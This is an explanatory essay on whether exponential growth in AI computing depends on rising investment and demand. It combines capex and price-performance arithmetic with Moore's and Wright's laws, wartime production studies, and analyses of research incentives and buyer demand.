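# Will incentives and investment sustain exponential computing growth, and what would happen if they stopped?

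## What is growing, and how much of the growth is bought with money

Compute means computing power, the amount of arithmetic that a machine, a company or the whole world can do. Artificial intelligence (AI) uses a lot of it to train models and then run them for users, and the amount has grown exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 large machines, reports that the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. By 2025 the largest of these machines held over 100,000 specialised chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

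Forecasts of AI usually extend curves like that one. But someone has to buy the chips each year, and unless their price falls as fast as the quantity grows, total spending grows too. Keeping up the recent pace takes exponentially growing capital, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The claim at issue is therefore that computing grows exponentially only while investors and buyers have reason to value more of it. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, treats the growth as persisting by itself.

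Forecasters care how much of the growth in compute is bought with money because more compute has so far been accompanied by better models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a factor of roughly 10,000. A forecast that extends this trend to 2030 is also a forecast of spending, even if only implicitly.

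### Units and prices

The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition. Engineers rate a chip by how many it can do per second. Because world totals in FLOP are too large to read easily, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of what the large chip designers have shipped, uses H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure.

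Peak rates come from specification sheets, but performance on real work also depends on memory, networking and software, so the two can differ widely. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still the best common unit available, but they measure the amount of hardware rather than how useful it is.

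Price-performance is how much computing one dollar buys. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years, which is a little over 30% growth a year. It grew faster than that between Nvidia's leading AI chips of 2016 and 2022. The price rose from $5,700 to $34,000, but the 2022 chip, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

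Part of the gain comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Designers have also rebuilt chips around the arithmetic that AI needs, and developers have learned to use less precise numbers, with 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, but there is little room to go below 4 bits. Moore's law describes transistor counts, and performance per dollar can grow at a different rate. In an older study of graphics processors, from which most AI chips descend, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the models common in machine-learning research, but only every 2.95 years for the top models of each period.

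Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The most important capex here is that of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars on capex in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that their capex has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in early 2023.

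This is a loose proxy for what the world spends on AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so other buyers account for a good deal of the spending. Capex also covers much besides chips. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, and servers account for only 60% of its total cost of ownership, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Worldwide sales of the chips in Epoch AI's price-performance series came to about $196 billion in 2025, less than half of the five hyperscalers' total capex that year.

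The chips that companies buy in a year are a flow, while the computing stock is everything installed and working at a given date, weighted by computing power. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so the working stock was smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it at about 16 million with a delay of one quarter and 12 million with a delay of two.

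### Spending times price-performance

The compute that companies buy in a year equals the dollars they spend times the compute that each dollar buys. Growth factors therefore multiply:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

This is true by definition, so any argument is about the numbers that go in. In May 2026 Epoch AI had hyperscaler capex growing about 70% a year and chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective a year:

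1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

At that rate, purchases double every ten or eleven months. The two factors multiply, so their shares of the growth can be compared by taking logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of 1.7, the spending factor, is 0.53, and that of 1.3 is 0.26, for a total of 0.79. Spending therefore accounts for about two thirds of the growth.

If spending stayed flat, the amount of computing bought would grow only 1.3 times a year and take more than two and a half years to double. Over five years it would grow less than fourfold, compared with about fiftyfold at 2.2 times a year.

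Capex growth could slow sharply without a crash. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has capex rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Consensus figures for three or four years ahead are weak evidence, but the people who value these companies are evidently not counting on four more years of 70% growth. The Epoch AI dashboard describes the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre size as ones that seem set to continue through 2030. Epoch AI's May newsletter, however, concludes that the leading laboratories cannot keep adding compute at their recent pace "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

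### Why the measured rates are higher

By the same newsletter's estimates, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, and OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. All three figures are well above 2.2, for different reasons.

Price-performance rises unevenly rather than by 30% every year. According to Epoch AI, it rose at 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at close to 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100 and related chips. The average dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024. Spending on chips rose from about $120 billion to $196 billion, a factor of 1.63, so the total performance purchased grew 3.1-fold, with better chips contributing more than extra spending that year. The series measures performance differently from H100-equivalents, which may be why the result is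 above 2.7.

The stock also grew faster than the formula because the formula describes annual purchases. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it began the year at a little under 7 million, and buyers added over 13 million, compared with about 5 million the year before. If purchases had grown only 2.2-fold in 2025, to 11 million, the stock would still have grown 2.6-fold, because purchases had risen so quickly after ChatGPT's release that the existing stock was small compared with what companies bought each year. This effect fades, because when purchases grow by a steady factor for long enough, the stock ends up growing by the same factor. With steady 2.2-fold growth, more than half of all the compute ever bought is less than a year old, which is also why Epoch AI can ignore worn-out chips without much error. Over a longer period, the stock's growth has been close to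 the formula. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, on an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

OpenAI's case is simpler, since its spending has grown much faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much compute, that would multiply the compute it buys by 3.9. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster still, about fourfold a year. One company's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the world's chips is rising, which cannot continue indefinitely.

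### The figures at the end of 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. The data show signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

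The estimate for price-performance has gone up. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, or 45% more before correcting for inflation. The 45% figure is the one to combine with capex, which is also not adjusted for inflation. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7× a year by 1.45 gives about 2.5×, in line with the growth in sales. The share of growth that comes from higher spending depends on which years and buyers are counted.

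| What grew | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Compute, per year | Share of growth from money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, May 2026 inputs | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Purchases, newer price-performance | 1.7 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Chips sold, 2025 against 2024 | 1.63 | 1.91 | 3.1 | 43% |
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 3.5 | 1.4 (implied) | 5 | 78% |

The 30% and 45% figures measure slightly different things. The lower one, which Epoch AI has used since it first published its hardware database, tracks leading chips across generations over a decade or more. The higher one tracks the chips buyers actually bought over twelve quarters, a period that includes a single large change of generation. It also includes Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to their procurement cost, which makes them look like better value than they are. For a forecast over several years,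 a growth factor between 1.3 and 1.5 seems fair, and the lower end is safer now that most of the easy gains from lower-precision arithmetic have been made.

Spending has not slowed. In February 2026 Epoch AI extended the 70% trend and projected hyperscaler capex of $155.1 billion for the first quarter; the actual figure was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI, 2026). In the third quarter Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their guidance for the whole year had fallen slightly, to between $720 and $740 billion, because Microsoft cut its own figure by $5 billion over late deliveries of capacity from other firms. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the four companies' total at nearly three times the level of two years before, which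 is also growth of about 70% a year.

All these splits treat spending and price-performance as separate, but price-performance may depend on spending. Chip makers fund better designs and new factories from current and expected sales, so a long freeze in spending could also lower the 1.3 figure for price-performance, and more than two thirds of the growth would then depend on money.

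## Does computing get cheaper with time, or only with demand?

If chips get cheaper each year regardless of how many people buy them, purchases of compute would still grow by about 30% a year if spending froze. If they get cheaper because factories make more of them, that growth rate would fall once orders stopped rising. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish in the historical record because the price of computing has fallen over the same decades that the quantity has risen.

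### Why the price has fallen

Kurzweil explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. As the writer Kevin Kelly recounts in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the chart goes back to 1900 and covers five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The improvement was exponential throughout, although for much of that time nobody was aiming at it. Hard disks, too, began improving exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, published his observation about chips. Kelly concludes that the trend originates in the technology, and that people notice it only afterwards.

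But The Technium essay also gives an example of money changing the pace. For 35 years IBM improved the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year, which kept it comfortably profitable. When smaller rivals began improving faster, IBM set itself a target of 60% a year in 1990. The companies all spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Progress was exponential before and after the change, but competition and larger research budgets made it faster.

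In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the former Nokia researcher Tuomi argued that chips had never followed a fixed pace. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. He never predicted the doubling every 18 months that most people quoted. If Intel's processors had followed that pace from 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million. The real doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 386 chip came out and 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Prices also fell unevenly. Adjusted for quality, memory chip prices fell 41% a year in the late 1970s but only about 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. For microprocessors, the annual fall ranged from 12% in 1988 to 66% in 1995.

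Kurzweil replied that growth with a longer or less regular doubling time is still exponential, and that Moore's law is only the latest stretch of a longer curve. Intel's first and last figures rise from 2,250 transistors to 42 million in 29 years, an average of one doubling every two years, which supports his first point.

Tuomi's more important argument is that chip makers could act as though demand were unlimited because other people kept inventing uses for chips. Calculators rescued the industry first, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the personal computer in the mid-1980s and the web in the mid-1990s. On this account, the technology advanced so regularly because new markets kept opening in time to absorb it. Kurzweil's chart doesn't rule this out, because the market for computing also grew enormously over the century it covers.

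Many people in the chip industry think the pace of progress came from companies agreeing on it. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Mollick (2006) notes that academics and journalists treat it as the leading example of one. A smaller transistor is useful only once the right machines, chemicals and design software all exist, and different companies supply them. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published a roadmap of what the industry would need and by when. A supplier could then develop a material for a chip that did not yet exist, trusting that others were keeping to the same dates. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) also describes Moore's law as a coordination device, for an industry whose technology made repeated doublings plausible for a long time.

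Tuomi rejects the self-fulfilling prophecy account, and the roadmap gives some support for his view. The 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for processors on a doubling every three years, so the companies were evidently coordinating around engineering estimates rather than that definition. Coordination probably still affected the pace. Moore recalled that once companies saw they were bringing out a new manufacturing process every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of one another. But each company keeps to the schedule because it expects to sell what it makes, so even if the prophecy account is right, progress depends on expected demand.

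Some computer scientists include demand in their explanation, arguing that chips, complete computers and the number of users must all grow exponentially together. A denser chip is wasted in a computer with slow memory or too few tasks to run in parallel, and a faster computer is wasted if nobody adopts it. Users in turn pay for the next chip factory, which costs more than the last. Adoption grows exponentially at first, because each user shows the technology to others, but it levels off in an S-shaped curve as non-users run out. Growth then continues only if the industry moves to a new technology or a new use. These computer scientists expect many more years of growth if the industry keeps making such moves.

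Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks that Moore's law is a special case of the experience curve, a pattern in most manufacturing industries in which the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Rhines plots the cost of an electronic switch against the number of switches ever made, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fall on a straight line from vacuum tubes to modern chips. Van Gerven (2023) writes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that this implies Soviet engineers cut off from the West, or aliens in another galaxy, would also have ended up cutting the cost exponentially. Rhines expects the cost per switch to keep falling indefinitely, even after Moore's law has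 ended.

Unlike Kurzweil's law, the experience curve does not make falling costs inevitable, because it makes cost depend on cumulative production. If nobody makes anything for a year, costs do not fall, however skilled the engineers are. Each further doubling of cumulative production also requires making as many new units as were made in all the years before.

### Two formulas

The view that cost falls with time is a generalised form of Moore's law. As a formula, with t for the time in years and m for the rate of decline, it is:

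cost = A × e^(−mt)

The experience curve is also known as Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The exponent b measures how steeply cost falls with experience. If cost falls 20% with every doubling of experience, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt). Wright's formula then makes cost proportional to e^(−bgt), which is the time formula with m = b × g. As long as output grows at a steady rate, the two formulas give the same costs in every year, so we can't use cost data to tell them apart.

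The time-based and demand-based explanations predict different costs once output stops growing. If unit cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −b, with b = 0.32, consider a factory whose output has grown 50% a year for a long time. Its cumulative output also grows 50% a year, so its unit cost falls by 1 − 1.5^(−0.32), or about 12% a year. That cumulative output is three times the latest year's output (1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² and so on). If annual output then stays constant, the total rises from 3 to 4, 5, 6 and 7 times that year's output. Each year adds a smaller fraction to the total, so unit cost falls more slowly.

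| Years after output freezes | Cumulative output | Fall in cost that year, experience curve | Cost, experience curve | Cost, time formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 9% | 91 | 88 |
| 2 | 5 | 7% | 85 | 77 |
| 3 | 6 | 6% | 80 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 5% | 76 | 59 |

In the first year, the gap between the two formulas is small enough to be mistaken for noise. After ten years, the cost is 62 on the experience curve and 27 on the time formula. If the factory closed, its unit cost would stay constant on the experience curve but keep falling 12% a year on the time formula.

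### Tests on past technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the formulas on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and memory chips. For each technology, they had between 10 and 39 years of figures for production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the data up to then and forecast the later costs. Comparing these forecasts with the actual costs gave them a large set of forecasting errors.

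They also tested four other formulas. In one, cost depends only on annual output, as it would if all the savings came from economies of scale. Another was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the last two combined cumulative output with either time or annual output.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time formula was close behind, and at long horizons the difference between them was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The formula based on annual output did clearly worse over short horizons, which suggests that learning matters as well as scale. The formula that combined time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Because cumulative output had grown along with time, the data gave little basis for separating the effects of the two.

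The near tie follows from the algebra. In almost every case cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured value of b was close to m divided by g. Nagy and colleagues also note that annual production rarely fell by much in their data. Because the database contains hardly any freezes, Wright's narrow win is weak evidence about what would happen in one.

Later work made the time formula more useful for forecasting but did not settle why costs fall. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the formula on 53 technologies. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift, in which it falls by an average percentage each year plus or minus a random shock, and they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. The model gave a good estimate of how large forecast errors would be at different horizons. So a forecaster can reasonably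 extrapolate the past yearly fall in chip prices as long as demand keeps growing as it has.

Higher production volume can lower costs, but lower prices also bring in more buyers, and in chips the two effects are hard to separate. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, promised to sell integrated circuits for much less than they cost to make, counting on costs to drop. Tuomi reports that the rest of the industry came to take this approach for granted. Low prices, set in the expectation of lower costs, led to the production volume that was supposed to bring costs down.

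A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use to explain the problem, gives an idea of how misleading this can be. In the model, cost falls with both time and experience:

cost = c₀ × (cumulative output)^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here a is the rate of decline from time alone. Demand grows by itself at a rate d, and it also rises as the price falls, with an elasticity ε. Someone who plots cost against cumulative output and credits the whole slope to experience will not measure b. They will measure

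(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose there is no learning, so b is zero, and cost falls with time at a rate of 0.12 a year. Demand grows by 0.28 a year on its own, and with an elasticity of 1 the falling cost adds another 0.12, for a total of 0.40. The measured slope is then 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, which looks like a 19% fall in cost with every doubling. An experience curve as neat as Rhines's could therefore, in principle, come from a technology that was getting cheaper for reasons other than learning.

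Fluctuations in production are of limited help in separating the effect of time from that of demand, because cumulative output smooths them out. In one wartime series on aircraft contracts, the standard deviation of monthly growth was 4.7 percentage points for output but only 0.6 for cumulative output.

### The Second World War as an experiment

Researchers need products whose output rose and then fell for reasons unrelated to their cost. Lafond and colleagues found hundreds of them among the military goods the United States produced during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and the March 1942 criteria for placing contracts ranked speed of delivery first and left out price. Later in the war, orders levelled off and fell. Time, output and cumulative output were still correlated, but much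 less closely than in most other studies.

Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 vehicles a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. If the savings had come only from scale, the labour per vehicle should have risen. By contrast, an earlier study of Boeing's Seattle factory, which made the B-17 bomber, found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed. Single cases like these can support either view, so the researchers pooled three sets of data and estimated the effects of time and experience together.

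| Data | Number of series | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the decline from time | Share from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% | 46% |

The simplest analysis of the labour data ignores time and gives a 20% fall per doubling, the same as Wright's original figure for aircraft. The table's 14% estimate accounts for time. Once the researchers had accounted for both time and experience, monthly output made almost no difference. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

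That split is approximate. The researchers had to estimate how much manufacturers had produced before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share attributed to time to as much as 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the margins of error are wide. Products also differed a good deal. For example, prices rose in the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, and the researchers left that branch out of the pooled estimate for contracts.

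Some of the gains attributed to experience in the labour data probably came from new machinery. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo vessels of the war, found that better equipment accounted for most of the improvement in labour productivity. The distinction matters for understanding how people learn, but much less for predicting the effect of a spending freeze, because orders funded both the machines and the practice.

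A surge in orders can also lower productivity elsewhere. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, manufacturing output relative to combined labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. These figures cover all of manufacturing, so aircraft and armoured cars could still have become cheaper. But learning in weapons production evidently did not make manufacturers more productive overall.

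### How far this applies to chips

American factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs during the war, whereas chip makers get much of their improvement by replacing the product. One study of memory chips in the review by Lafond and colleagues found strong spillovers of experience between companies in different countries, but clear evidence that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Practice on the old chip is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that the new one is cheaper. A more likely reason is that sales of the old chip pay for the research and factories behind the new one. Each doubling of density has taken more research than the last. If so, cost would still follow cumulative output fairly closely while sales grew, but a company could break the link by cutting its research budget or by protecting it through a slump.

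The share of progress that the wartime study credits to time also depends partly on spending. It includes everything unrelated to the output of one product, such as ideas from other industries, and somebody paid to develop many of those ideas. If only AI companies stopped raising their spending, chip makers would still learn from making processors for phones and personal computers. If demand for all kinds of chips stalled, some of the progress that seems to come with time would probably stop too.

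A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters if spending stops growing. It assumes that spending has long grown 70% a year and price-performance 30%, the rates Epoch AI used in May 2026, and that spending then stays flat. If only time matters, price-performance keeps rising 30% a year. If only experience matters, the experience exponent b must be about 0.33 to produce the earlier 30% growth, and the gains shrink as cumulative output grows more slowly. If time and experience contributed equally to past growth, time alone adds about 14% a year and b is about 0.17.

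| What lowers the cost | Price-performance growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Compute bought in year 5, against the last year before the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3.7 times |
| Half time, half experience | 24% | 22% | 21% | 19% | 2.6 times |
| Experience only | 18% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 1.7 times |

The gains fade faster here than in the factory example because output was growing faster before the freeze, which makes the slowdown sharper. A fixed budget still buys more units each year as the price falls, but that offsets only a little of the loss. Growth eventually settles at about 17% a year with the even split and heads towards zero with experience alone. The calculation counts only AI chips as experience, so it overstates the loss if manufacturers learn just as much from making other chips.

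The wartime results make it unlikely that costs fall only with time or only with demand, at least for manufacturing in general. An even split between the two is a reasonable starting point for chips, but it comes from bombers and armoured cars and could be wrong in either direction. Past slumps in chip sales offer a more direct test, but the effect of a long freeze would depend above all on whether chip makers kept paying for new designs and factories while their revenue stayed flat.

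## What makes it pay to build a better chip

Chip makers pay for research years before they can sell the results, so they keep improving the technology only while they expect later sales to cover the cost. In *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, Vipul Naik (2014) doubted that computing growth would stay exponential, because buyers might lose interest in better machines before engineers reached any physical limit. The essay was connected with contract work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

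### Sunk research and expected sales

Money spent on research is gone whether or not the product sells, but the knowledge remains and costs almost nothing to keep. Other investments are easier to undo. If fewer people fly between two cities, an airline can move its planes to another route, and fares on the first route rise again. A chipmaker can't recover its research money by abandoning a better manufacturing process, so it keeps using the process, or sells it if the company fails. A fall in demand therefore doesn't raise production costs, though it may stop them from falling further. This resembles the experience curve, except that the savings come from research rather than practice.

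Companies do the research before they can sell the chips, so they have to act on the demand they expect. In the internet bubble of 1998 to 2001, investors put large sums into networks and chip making because they expected sales that never came, and the technology stayed cheaper afterwards. Naik does not go as far as recommending bubbles, because the same money might have paid for something more valuable. One reader who replied to the essay added that people who lose money in a bubble become less willing to invest in the next technology.

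The incentive also depends on how many customers would buy at each price. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and research could cut that to $5. If the only customers are 30 people who would each pay $100, the maker already earns 30 × $90 = $2,700, and the research would add 30 × $5 = $150. If the customers are 300 people who would each pay $10, the maker earns nothing now and would earn 300 × $5 = $1,500 after the research. People who would pay only $1 add nothing, because the product would still cost more than that to make. If the research costs $1,000, it is worth doing for the 300 customers but not for the 30.

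A technology that keeps getting cheaper needs a new and larger group of buyers each time its price falls. Rich customers paid for mobile phones in 1994 and middle-income customers in 2004, and by 2014 many poor people could afford one. If the next group will pay only a hundredth of the current price, no company will fund the research needed to reach that price. Investors also rarely fund a thousandfold improvement all at once, even if the final product would be worth it, so each smaller step has to make money.

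In this example, the extra profit depends on how many units people buy and hardly at all on how rich they are. A handful of companies can therefore fund progress as well as a mass market can if each buys hundreds of thousands of chips, as the hyperscalers do. The example leaves out improvements in quality. If the 30 rich customers would pay $150 for a product that works twice as fast, the maker gains 30 × $50 = $1,500 from them too. Computer buyers have long paid such premiums, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A top machine might be 10% faster than the next best and cost 30% more.

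Progress is faster when the same research helps every group of buyers, but with flash drives it often didn't. In 2014, the makers of one-terabyte drives, which cost $3,000, were struggling to fit everything into a small case. For ordinary drives the main cost was the memory chip, and for the cheapest ones it was packaging and other fixed costs. A better memory chip therefore did little for buyers of the most expensive or the cheapest drives.

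### When buyers have enough

For demand to support exponential growth, people must always want a fixed multiple of what they have. For example, they might be satisfied only with three times as much disk space per dollar, and once they have that, only with three times as much again. Naik calls this proportional desire and thinks it describes people badly.

The evidence is mostly personal. In the 1990s Naik had a computer with a 270-megabyte hard disk, which filled up with documents and a few games. By 2013 a new computer came with 500 gigabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, and space was a concern only for films. Flash drives also became larger and cheaper. In 2005 a 128-megabyte drive cost about $50 and was often nearly full. In 2012 two 32-gigabyte drives cost $32 in total, so the price of a gigabyte had fallen from about $390 to 50 cents. In 2014 Naik's friends said they would pay between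 $45 and $85 for a one-terabyte drive, when a drive an eighth of that size sold for about $85.

The National Research Council noted that computers had spent nearly all their processing time idle. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) report that people once replaced their PCs every four years but by 2016 did so every five to six, and that the average life of an American smartphone rose from 23 months in 2014 to 31 in 2018. They attribute these changes to slower improvement in chips rather than to satisfied customers. The two causes are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. People buy less when new machines are hardly better, and companies then have less money to improve them.

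The usual reply is that people find new uses for computing once they have it. Readers of Naik's essay mentioned smartphones, high-resolution cameras and online storage. Naik answered that online backup could increase the need for disk space perhaps fourfold, which is small compared with exponential growth. He added that streaming reduces the need because many customers share one copy of a film. New uses also tend to need several technologies to improve together. If five technologies each have an independent 80% chance of keeping pace for a decade, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. That figure is probably too low, because investors tend to fund complementary technologies together, which links their chances.

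History supports the reply better than Naik's arithmetic does. Tuomi describes a series of such rescues in the chip industry, from calculators to the web. The National Research Council complained in 2011 that no "killer app", a program so useful that people buy a computer to run it, had appeared outside gaming for at least a decade. But it expected demand in large data centres to have no real limit, and the next big use, AI, appeared there. Nobody could have relied on the timing, however. A chip maker in 2011 would have had to pay for years of research without knowing that AI would create demand for the results.

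Another reader argued that a pause would do little harm even if demand disappeared. Investors would move their money to other industries, the economy would keep growing, and computing research would be easier to afford later. In the reader's example, the world's capacity to pay for research doubles every ten years, and computing gets half its usual share for ten years from 2014. The reader estimated that progress due by 2044 would arrive 1.75 years late. The delay is even shorter if progress depends on the total amount of research done. The cut would remove 7.2 years' worth of research at the 2014 level, but by 2044 the annual budget would be eight times that level, so researchers would catch up in under a year.

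That result depends on computing regaining its share. If the share stayed at half, the delay would be about nine years. The example also assumes that teams and suppliers can resume at full strength after ten lean years, and that the rest of the economy does not slow down. Naik accepted that progress might stall and resume, but pointed out that if people had become satisfied with most products, the whole economy would grow more slowly.

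### Whether AI has restored the demand

A satisfied PC owner gains almost nothing from a faster machine. In some fields, though, more compute keeps improving the results, but each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five such fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly growth in compute used | Share of variation in performance explained by compute |
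|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 points on the Elo rating scale | 38% | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 51% | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% |

The protein figures come from only five systems, and the researchers had usable drilling data for only one company. Correlations over time can also mislead, but in these fields engineers have tested the effect directly, for instance by giving a weather model twice as long to run. The pattern in every case is roughly:

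performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If each point of performance is worth the same to a user, ten times the compute is worth the same whether they start with one chip or a million. This is proportional desire, and it comes from the problem rather than the user's psychology. BP had another reason to want more compute, because the easy oil was taken first. With the same compute, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year.

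But proportional desire does not by itself make anyone spend more. Let V be the yearly value of a tenfold increase in compute, C the amount of compute used in a year and p its price. The user chooses C to make V × log₁₀(C) − p × C as large as possible, which happens when

p × C = V / 2.3

The best budget depends on the value of a tenfold increase in compute, not on the price of compute. If a tenfold increase is worth $100 million a year, the user should spend about $43 million a year. When the price halves, the same budget buys twice as much compute. With this kind of demand, the amount of compute would grow as fast as price-performance, about 30% a year at the lower estimate. Spending would also grow 70% a year only if the value of each tenfold increase grew at that rate.

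In chess, the value of extra compute fell. The cost of the hardware behind the best chess programs rose until 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. After Deep Blue won, people preferred cheaper systems and the cost fell, but the programs kept improving. By 2021 the best, Stockfish, had a rating 665 points above the highest any human had reached. More compute still raised ratings, but few people had a reason to pay for it. Go hardware was also especially expensive in 2008 and in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

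AI systems sold for general work are more likely to become more valuable with each improvement. A small gain in reliability can turn a program that needs constant checking into one that does a week's work by itself, which many more people would buy. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* starts from the principle that economies have no fixed "lump of labor". When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, and human work keeps its value in the long run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any work a person can. If companies could use such AI in place of workers, the demand for chips to run it would be as hard to satisfy as the demand for workers.

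AI laboratories also compete with one another. The National Research Council observed that companies have always bought faster computers partly to gain an advantage over their rivals. The advantage comes from having several times as much computing power as the others. This competition keeps orders growing even when the absolute benefit is uncertain, but the demand is fragile because each laboratory could safely spend less if the others did.

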